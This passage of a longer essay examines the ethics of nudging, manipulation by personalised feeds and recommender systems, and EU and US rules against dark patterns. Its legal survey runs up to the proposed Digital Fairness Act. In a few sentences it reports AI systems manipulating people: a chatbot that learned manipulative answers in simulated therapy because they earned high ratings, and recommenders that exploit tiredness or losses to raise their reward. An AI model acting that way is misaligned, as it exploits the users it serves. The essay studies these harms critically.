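The argument is stronger where a random arrangement would be absurd. A standard car insurance policy must either include a full right to sue after an accident or leave it out. New Jersey left it out, and about 20% of drivers paid to add it. Pennsylvania included it, and 75% kept it. Legislators who know this can't claim that either default is neutral. They could make every driver decide, which Sunstein and Thaler call "coerced choosing", but the two point out that some people would rather not choose.

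The inevitability argument therefore removes an excuse for harmful defaults without showing that any particular aim is legitimate. A web page must have some order, but a shop doesn't have to study each visitor and pick the order that makes that visitor buy.

### Control and transparency

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, Gingerich 2015). In a longer extract in the blog post *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they compare a driver whom the law coerces into wearing a seat belt with a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer options but still makes a choice, while the man has lost control of his own evaluation. They find shaping people's choices "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it takes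 away this control.

In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) answered that people keep their agency because they can still refuse, and that they always exercise it within some choice architecture. But people who are free to refuse may never think of doing so, and influences aren't all equal just because some influence is always present. Hausman and Welch's objection is strongest against nudges that work through inattention, and has little force against a text message that reminds a heart patient to take his pills.

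Bovens (2008) notes in *The Ethics of Nudge* that people readily add an expensive radio when they buy a new car, but would never pay the same price for it the next day. Once somebody points this out, they try to be more consistent, which suggests that they were acting on a rule they don't endorse.

Bovens therefore asks for transparency and distinguishes two kinds. A government that announces it will use nudges has *type transparency*. This is too weak a safeguard, because a government could announce subliminal messages in the same way. *Token transparency* means that people can detect each particular nudge. Bovens requires only that a watchful person could work out what the arrangement is for and raise the alarm. That is possible in a cafeteria, even without a sign beside the salads, but not with subliminal images.

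De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that being able to detect a nudge is only weakly connected to being able to resist it. Someone who hates salad, for example, will walk past it without noticing that someone put it first to encourage people to take it.

### Experiments with disclosed nudges

Bovens also thought that nudges "work best in the dark", so designers would make them less effective by being open about them. Michaelsen (2024) reviewed the experiments on this in *Transparency and nudging*. Nearly all of them added a message telling people about the nudge, and in most, the nudge worked as well with the message as without it.

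Disclosing a default sometimes weakened its effect. In one experiment, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when a message disclosed the default. In another, which used hypothetical choices, disclosure made people less likely to accept luxury features in a flat but not environmentally friendly ones. People may resist a disclosed nudge mainly when they doubt its purpose.

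In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), Bruns, Fillon and colleagues pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that disclosing a nudge increased the behaviour it promoted. They could not detect this increase in the few studies that also had a group with no nudge. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether disclosure strengthened the nudge or the disclosure message was persuasive by itself.

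These experiments have other limits. Defaults account for 88% of the effects, and nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory. The stakes were usually low, and the most common task was deciding whether to do the researcher a favour by answering extra questions. Michaelsen also found that in several studies only about half the participants, or fewer, correctly answered simple comprehension questions. The experiments therefore show that telling people about a default seldom weakens it, but they provide less evidence about people who understand what they have been told.

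These results also cannot settle Hausman and Welch's objection. If a disclosed default still works, people may agree with it, or it may sway them even though they know about it, and their choices look the same in both cases.

### Are there true preferences to respect?

The phrase "as judged by themselves" assumes that people have judgements a designer can consult. The economist Robert Sugden (2016) argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of it. On one reading, a person's judgement is what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This reading assumes an *inner rational agent* with stable preferences, trapped inside an error-prone shell. Sugden sees no psychological basis for such an agent, since even a customer who made no errors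 might take whichever dish came first.

The other reading covers people who admit to a lapse of self-control. When Thaler removed a bowl of cashews before dinner, his guests thanked him. But a man who has eaten fatty food for years, believing it was sensible, has not failed by his own standards. Anyone who nudges him is relying on expert judgement instead of his. Sugden says only that the phrase "as judged by themselves" does not describe such a nudge, not that the nudge would be wrong.

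Sunstein (2017) replied in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that he and Thaler had never denied being paternalists. Their paternalism concerns the means to people's own ends, as when a satnav picks the route to a destination its user has entered. He also thinks lapses of self-control are common. In a quick online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some issue with self-control.

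In a rejoinder, Sugden pointed out that the survey question covered any self-control issue, however small, and opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He preferred to look at how many people restrain themselves when they can. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock themselves out of their accounts about 3,000 times a week, or once for every 900 users. This is also a weak test, since many gamblers may have nothing to control and a weekly figure doesn't show how many ever use the button.

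Nudges are harder to judge when they create the preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, but declines if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be content either way, so Thomas's own judgement can't settle which advice the doctor should give. The doctor would have to consider Thomas's welfare directly or find out what well-informed people usually choose.

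Sugden even doubts that Thomas will stay content. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that uses the opposite frame and wish he had decided differently. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, also rejects "purified" preferences as the standard, because behavioural economics has found that people lack a stable ranking of their options.

Sugden's argument is stronger where preferences depend on presentation, as Sunstein partly concedes. But people also have many aims that they would state however the question was worded, such as not buying a warranty by accident. For those aims, "as judged by themselves" is a usable test, and a pre-ticked warranty box fails it.

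### One feed and three accounts of manipulation

Suppose a shopping feed learns that Maya buys twice as often after eleven at night. She is tired by then, but the system records only times and sales. It starts holding its most profitable offers until eleven.

On one account, manipulation *bypasses reason*. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine traces this view to a division of the mind into automatic and reflective processes, like the two systems in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. On this view, only the reflective processes can respond to genuine reasons, so an influence aimed at the automatic ones bypasses a person's reasoning.

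Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as *hidden influence*. Their definition, which Klenk quotes in *(Online) Manipulation*, requires that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Klenk argues that manipulation is *careless* influence. The manipulator chooses a method because it works and does not care whether it shows the other person any reasons.

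The table applies the three accounts to different versions of Maya's feed.

| Version of the feed | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds offers until eleven and doesn't tell her | Manipulative, if it works through tiredness | Manipulative, if she couldn't easily find out | Manipulative |
| Does the same, and she knows | Manipulative, if it still works through tiredness | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
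| Shows a fair price comparison at eleven to help her decide, without explaining the timing | Not manipulative | Possibly manipulative | Not manipulative |

The accounts disagree most clearly when Maya knows what the feed is doing. Klenk argues that openness doesn't prevent manipulation, and borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He wants her to feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Nothing about this is hidden, but most people would call it manipulative. But Klenk grants that hiddenness is a simple way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually open.

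The other two accounts also have problems. Maya may buy at eleven because she is tired, or because her children are asleep and it is her first free hour. The sales log would look the same either way, so an operator who wants to know whether the feed bypasses her reason needs other evidence, such as how often she cancels orders the next morning. The carelessness account covers a great deal, including pleasant music in a shop, so it doesn't help much in judging how serious a wrong is.

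### Manipulation without an intention

The feed has no concept of tiredness, and perhaps nobody at the shop has noticed the pattern. If manipulation requires a plan to exploit a weakness, nobody has manipulated Maya. The hidden influence account may also miss this case, since Klenk thinks its most plausible version requires someone to hide the influence on purpose.

Klenk notes that a firm can use a behavioural technology to manipulate people, or the technology can itself be, in some sense, a manipulator. A later blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, focuses on *non-accidental* influence, which can include the influence of recommender systems. Maya's feed is an example. The system keeps the late offers because they raise sales, and would drop them if they no longer did. She sees them because of their effect on her, although no person or program intended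 to use her tiredness.

The carelessness account fits such cases best, because the system is rewarded only for sales, regardless of Maya's reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk renames the idea *indifference*, because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan carefully. Exploitation, as defined for the kettle shop, doesn't require intention either.

### What a hypernudge adds

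In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word *hypernudge* for steering that software fits to each person and keeps updating as new data arrive. The salads in a cafeteria stay where the staff put them, and everyone sees the same arrangement, whereas Maya's feed differs from her neighbour's, is there whenever she picks up her phone, and changes after each thing she does. Yeung argued that notices and consent forms don't resolve doubts about whether such steering is legitimate.

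Sunstein's satnav has all of these features. It is personal, gives directions throughout the journey and recalculates when the driver misses a turn. Few people object to it, because the driver chooses the destination. These features don't make steering wrong by themselves, but personalisation and adaptation weaken two protections that the defence of ordinary nudges relies on.

Personalisation makes steering harder to detect. Bovens's watchful customer sees the same food line as everyone else and can complain on their behalf, but Maya sees only her own feed and can't tell from it that other people got the same offers at noon.

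Refusing is less effective when the system adapts. A customer who has learned to walk past the salads can keep avoiding them the same way. If Maya learns to ignore offers at eleven, the feed will try another hour or another wording, using each refusal to help find an offer she won't refuse.

Continuous steering mostly makes the same problem bigger, since a hundred manipulative offers do more harm than one. It raises a new question only when it goes on long enough to change what Maya wants.

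### The earlier self and the later self

Suppose that after a year Maya has come to love shopping at night and is glad of the feed, although she would have objected at the start. Her earlier and later selves disagree, as Bob's did about the conspiracy theories. Sunstein gives one example against relying on the later self's approval and one in favor of it. The hero of Orwell's *1984* ends up loving Big Brother, but that hardly excuses his captors. In the other example, a driver who likes talking on his phone at the wheel stops after seeing vivid warnings, and later can't imagine why anyone would do it.

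Bovens offers two tests of whether a new preference is genuine. It should fit with the person's other preferences, and it should last once the nudge is removed. In the fable, a fox stops liking grapes he can't reach. His new preference fails the first test if he still likes other summer fruit, and the second if he eats grapes again once someone lowers the vine. Maya's new preference could pass both, because she may come to value shopping in general and keep doing it after deleting the app. The tests measure how deep a change is, and a deep change that she never wanted may be more worrying than a shallow one.

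Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking people about their *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that changed their taste would be helping them. People also care how their tastes change. They may welcome a change they set out to make but resent the same change if someone else engineered it.

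This is a better standard than the safe shifts that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used, which can penalise changes that users want. But Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then satisfy them. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how hard they would be to change. The earlier Maya may also have conflicting preferences. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants from practical goals, identity and values, and at eleven she may want both to buy new shoes and to save for a house.

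Ashton and Franklin also suggest that recommenders ask for consent by telling users how an item is likely to change them before showing it, much as film ratings warn of violence. This requires a good forecast, but the forecasting method described earlier was tested on simulated users. Consent is also hard to give when people can't know what it will be like to have their new preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses this problem under the name *transformative experience*, with having a first child as a standard example.

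Making changes reversible protects people from some mistakes, but resetting a feed doesn't undo its effects on the user. In the experiment on X, people who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found through it. Someone whose tastes have changed may also not want to go back.

These remedies would work better together. The shop could ask Maya at the start which changes she would welcome, give her regular breaks from personalised offers, and ask again at the end of a break. If both answers favour the change, there is little to object to. If they conflict, neither self has an automatic right to decide, but the shop should not decide either, because it profits from the change.

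### Designer, operator and advertiser

Suppose a software company designed Maya's feed, the shop runs it, and a shoe brand pays for each sale. Nobody decided to exploit her tiredness, but people can be responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, as when a driver neglects worn brakes.

By that standard, the shop bears most of the responsibility. It made profit the reward, it can see which orders customers cancel, and it can switch the system off. It may not have been able to predict that the system would settle on eleven o'clock, but the general risk is foreseeable because other learning systems have found unwelcome ways to earn their reward.

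The designer is responsible for warning about known risks and for giving the shop a way to see what the system has learned. The brand bears little responsibility if it knows only its sales figures, but more if it asks to reach people late at night or keeps paying after it learns why the offers work.

In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) describes an objection that he and Cosma Shalizi raised to government nudges, which is that nudging gives officials little feedback. A shop with a learning system gets plenty of feedback, but not about whether customers regret their choices. Not knowing is a poor excuse, because the shop could have asked them.

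### Teaching people to choose

Another response is to improve people's skills instead of arranging their choices. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff set out this approach, called *boosting*, in 2017. A boost teaches a skill that people can apply to their own goals, or ignore.

One boost teaches people to turn percentages into counts. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy people. So only 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%, though many people assume that a positive result means they are probably ill. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer found in 2001 that people who learned to use counts retained the skill better than those who learned to put the percentages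 into a formula.

Boosting avoids several of the objections to nudging. It works through understanding, people can see what the teacher is doing, and the teacher needs to know less about what they want. Maya, for example, could learn to leave everything in her basket until morning. She would then be nudging herself, which Bovens sees little to object to.

But learning takes time and interest, which tired people lack. In the mock streaming site experiment, many people failed to protect their privacy even when instructed to. Boosting can also leave users to resist a harmful design that stays in place, which is close to Chater and Loewenstein's complaint about individual remedies. It is better suited to medical statistics, where the same method works every time, than to a feed that changes when users learn to resist it.

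## Laws and design safeguards against exploitative steering, from 2018

Consumer law used to concentrate on what sellers say, so a shop that told the truth could usually arrange its page to its own advantage without breaking the law. A pre-ticked warranty box, for example, contains no false statement. Since 2014, EU customers have been able to reclaim any extra payment that a trader obtained through a pre-ticked box or another default they had to reject. From 2018, lawmakers applied the same thinking to privacy settings, feeds and cancellation pages.

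### Consent and symmetry

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Under the GDPR, when a company relies on consent to use personal data, the consent is valid only if the person gives it through a clear action and knows what they are agreeing to. Leaving a default unchanged therefore does not count as consent. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a case about the lottery site Planet49 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to cookies.

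Many sites then relied on effort instead of defaults, letting users accept cookies with one click but requiring several to refuse them. The French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for this in December 2021. The cookie banner experiment supports targeting this practice, since hiding the other choices behind an extra click raised acceptance most.

In 2020, California voters approved an amendment that added a provision on dark patterns to the state's 2018 privacy law. Under it, agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent. Regulations from 2023 add a symmetry rule, under which the path to the more private option may not be longer or harder than the path to the less private one. A company's intent is evidence but not decisive, so a layout produced by automated testing can also break the rule. In 2025, the state's privacy agency fined Honda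 $632,500, partly because its cookie tool required two steps to opt out and one to opt back in.

An inspector can check whether two options are symmetrical by counting the clicks each one takes, without studying anyone's state of mind. But a page can make both options equally quick to choose and still steer people through its wording.

### Platforms and feeds without profiling

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to online platforms since February 2024, covers more than consent. It forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has two large gaps. It applies to platforms such as marketplaces and social networks but not to online shops that sell only their own goods, and it excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices already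 covers.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for selling the blue tick, which had once shown that the site had verified the account holder. This was close to an ordinary false statement. The Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 went further, because it concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender system. The Commission based that finding on the platform's duty to assess and reduce risks, not on Article 25.

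Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or interests from their data. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep such a feed once they had chosen it. The apps had been switching people back to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal.

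The option of a feed without profiling protects people only partly, because such a feed can still rank posts by popularity and so exploit weaknesses that most people share. In the 100-choice task, a fixed schedule, the same for everyone, produced most of the steering. The experiment on X suggests that opting out also does not undo the changes a profiled feed has already made in people.

### Subscription traps in the United States

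The United States has no general federal law on manipulative interfaces, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has mostly used its old powers against deceptive and unfair practices. In 2022, it accused the finance company Credit Karma of telling people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards when almost a third of those who applied were turned down. The company's A/B tests had shown that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than telling people they had excellent odds. The FTC cited those tests as evidence of what the company knew, and Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million.

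In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their informed consent. The case was more about the steps Amazon's website took users through than about any single claim it made. Canceling Prime took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, according to the complaint, and Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic. The FTC relied largely on a 2010 law that requires online sellers of renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, get express consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

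Shortly before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled within days of the trial starting for $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the six-click cancellation process was illegal.

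In 2024 the FTC adopted a general rule, known as "click to cancel", that would have made leaving a subscription as easy as joining. The rule would also have spared the agency from arguing each case separately. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, including manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

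Suppose a betting app rewards its recommender for the amount customers stake. The recommender learns to show high-stakes games to people who have just lost several bets in a row, although nobody instructed it to. Some of these customers are deep in debt.

| Element | What the ban requires | The betting app |
|---|---|---|
| Technique (first ban only) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Arguable, because no person chose the timing |
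| Distorted behaviour (both bans) | A material change, whether as the aim or only as the effect | Likely, if customers bet much less when games appear at random times |
| Impaired decision (first ban only) | A decision the person would not otherwise have made, because the technique appreciably impaired their ability to decide | Harder to show from betting records alone |
| Significant harm (both bans) | Harm that happened or is reasonably likely | Met if people lose their rent money, but not if they lose a few pounds |
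| Exploited vulnerability (second ban only) | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation | Arguable for people in serious debt, but not for someone who is only upset |

In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission takes the view that the first ban can cover manipulation that a system learned by itself, despite the word "purposefully", which seems to exclude the betting app. A system might learn to manipulate because manipulative answers earned high ratings in training, as happened with the chatbot in the simulated therapy sessions. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge could read "purposefully" more narrowly. The second ban requires no particular technique, so it may fit the betting app better, provided that debt counts as a specific economic situation.

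The company need not have intended any harm. The Act's preamble allows for effects from outside the system and beyond the company's control, but a firm that sets the reward and can see its customers' losses would struggle to rely on that. The preamble also treats ordinary lawful advertising as acceptable in itself.

Most commercial steering causes much less than significant harm. Maya, whose shopping feed learned to hold its offers until she was tired, loses only the money she spent on shoes. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that chatbots and customer service assistants face few duties under the Act unless they are explicitly manipulative. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems and leave both bans on steering unchanged.

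### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would reach cases like Maya's more easily. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still amend or reject it. Its explanatory memorandum says that the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices was conceived before "the data and attention economy". The act would replace that directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add rules on digital design.

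Article 10 would forbid online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA but would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the kettle shop. Article 10 would not require significant harm. It covers "operating" an interface as well as designing one, so a shop could probably not defend itself by saying its software had found the pattern.

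Annex I lists practices that would be unfair in all circumstances, so an authority would not have to prove their effect in each case. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in a Czech trade magazine, counts 62 of them, including ten dark patterns. Among these are creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, as confirmshaming does. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the list also includes fake notifications and needlessly complicated ways to refuse. The Commission could add further dark patterns to the list without a new law.

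The rules on personalisation are narrower. The proposal would bar traders from targeting advertisements by profiling people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, or by using sensitive data such as health or religion. It would also bar them from setting personalised prices that are likely to harm people they know to be minors or vulnerable. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits it, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. Maya is an adult and her feed changes the timing of offers, not the price, so she would have to rely on Article 10.

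Article 17 deals with addictive design, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for visiting every day. Companies would largely have to let users switch these features off. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, even when the user buys nothing. This would extend consumer law, which has mostly protected people's money, to the time they spend on a feed.

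Articles 26 and 27 would regulate software agents that make contracts for consumers. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only some (for example, those above a set price) or let the agent buy freely. Consumers could change this setting at any time. Dolejš reports that the legal scholar Christoph Busch, whose work the impact assessment draws on, sees a duty to inform consumers as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

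These controls govern what an agent may do for its user. They give less protection against a shop that steers the agent, as the simulated grocery did with its message about other shoppers. Article 10 refers to manipulating consumers, so a court might have to decide whether it also covers misleading a consumer's software.

In widespread cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply a year after entering into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as a short time to redesign so many websites.

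### Objections to the proposal

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome much of the act's text but call its title a misnomer, because the act would also govern physical shops. They also make a more practical objection, that the Commission could update only the digital part of the blacklist. They would let it update the whole list, so that it could still ban a trick that traders move offline.

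Digital-rights groups object most to the off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), writes that the Commission considered having addictive features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and users' experience. She expects the settings to be awkward and annoy people, as cookie banners did, until someone proposes to weaken the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred features to be opt-in. That figure comes from people who chose to respond and already wanted action, so it does not measure public opinion. Her prediction about the switch is more persuasive, because people so often keep defaults.

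In *Geplante EU-Regeln für gerechte digitale Märkte* (Hutmacher, Naderer and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert statements, the psychologist Fabian Hutmacher questions the word "addictive", saying that only a small minority of users meet the diagnostic criteria for addiction. He agrees that these designs keep people online longer than they would like, which may be reason enough to regulate them.

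Three retail trade associations say in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that existing law largely covers dark patterns and that authorities should enforce it first. They also complain of heavy compliance costs. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that many of these designs are already illegal, but argues that new rules are needed because the designs spread while regulators had to establish unfairness through a complex assessment each time. A short list of banned designs would solve that problem better than more enforcement of a vague standard. Games companies face more specific restrictions, including a ban on selling *loot boxes* (random rewards) to minors. Two of their associations told Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) that the act would mean "game over" for the industry in Europe.

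The definition of a vulnerable consumer would include people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune or circumstance. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, a press release from the technology association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) calls this test vague and warns that firms might have to monitor people to find out who is vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the test is too strict, since exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. Both criticisms have merit. A firm that has to detect weakness in order to avoid exploiting it will collect the data it would need to exploit it. Rules that protect everyone, such as a ban on hiding the option to refuse, avoid this problem.

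CCIA Europe also fears that the ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider could cover reminders to turn on two-step login. Legislators could prevent this with an exception for security.

### Choice screens and limits

A *choice screen* makes people pick an option instead of giving them a default. Google has shown one for search engines on new Android phones in Europe since 2020. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with American desktop users. When Google users had to choose a search engine, Microsoft's Bing gained only 1.1 percentage points. But among people who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% wanted to keep it afterwards. Many people also stayed with Bing when the researchers changed the default. A choice screen evidently does little for people who have tried only one option. To get an informed choice of feed,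 a platform could let people use each version for two weeks before asking them to choose.

Limits that people set for themselves reduced phone app use by 16% in Allcott's earlier field experiment. TikTok's limit for teenagers had much less effect. It asked them to enter a passcode to continue after 60 minutes a day, and daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that the American broadcaster NPR reported in 2024. The two cases involved different people and apps, but the designers of the limits also had different incentives. The off switch in Article 17 could likewise be effective or ineffective, depending on the incentives of whoever designs it.

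### Easier exits

There is good evidence that making cancellation difficult keeps people paying, though less of it comes from randomised trials. Business Insider reported in 2022 that Prime cancellations had at one point fallen by 14% after Amazon introduced its "Iliad" cancellation process. Making it as easy to cancel as to sign up should undo that kind of effect, but it helps only people who remember that they have a subscription.

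In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney studied subscribers who forget to cancel. They found that cancellations jumped when a bank replaced a subscriber's payment card and the subscriber had to renew actively. They estimate that inattention raises sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. A law that ended unused subscriptions automatically, or required a yearly confirmation, would probably save forgetful customers more than a shorter cancellation page would.

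### Asking people what they want

Field tests of ranking by stated preference, in the audit of Twitter and on the video platform that trained on questionnaires, had mostly encouraging results, though such ranking can narrow the range of views people see. The feedback buttons that platforms already provide have done less well. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) followed 22,722 volunteers on YouTube and compared the recommendations they got after rejecting a video with those a control group got. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" only 11%. Penalties for shifting users' preferences, a more ambitious remedy, have worked only on simulated users.

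### Audits and design records

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors check whether a platform has met its obligations, which is not the same as testing whether its recommender leaves people worse off. There is little evidence yet that the audits reduce harmful steering. Since October 2025, outside researchers have been able to apply for the platforms' internal data, which could produce better evidence.

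EDRi (2026) proposes that companies also keep design logs and run fairness tests on systems that influence decisions. Nobody has tried making this a general duty, but the Credit Karma case suggests that such records would be useful. An inspector would learn more from a log showing that a shop had compared offers at noon with offers at eleven, and kept the later ones, than from looking at Maya's screen.

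### Tests that wait

Some companies have changed their designs after measuring the effects for longer. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), at Google, found in *Focusing on the Long-term* that people who saw many poor advertisements learned to ignore advertisements in general. Google included this effect in the measure it used to judge tests, and halved the number of search advertisements on phones. Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that sending fewer notifications reduced visits at first, but that visits recovered over about a year and use then rose. Longer measurement helped users in these cases because annoying them turned out to be unprofitable, but it would not detect a design that people regret yet keep using.

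So far, regret itself has been measured only in laboratory experiments such as the transaction test. Counting refunds is an obvious way to measure it on a working website, but a shop has to do it carefully. In the earlier warranty example, 540 of the pre-ticked box's 900 sales were unwanted, against 40 of the ordinary box's 400. If half of the unwilling buyers claim a refund and the shop subtracts those sales, the pre-ticked box still wins by 630 to 380. Even if all of them claim, the two boxes only tie at 360. The ordinary box can win only if the shop's own measure or a regulator penalises each unwanted sale by more than the sale brought in.
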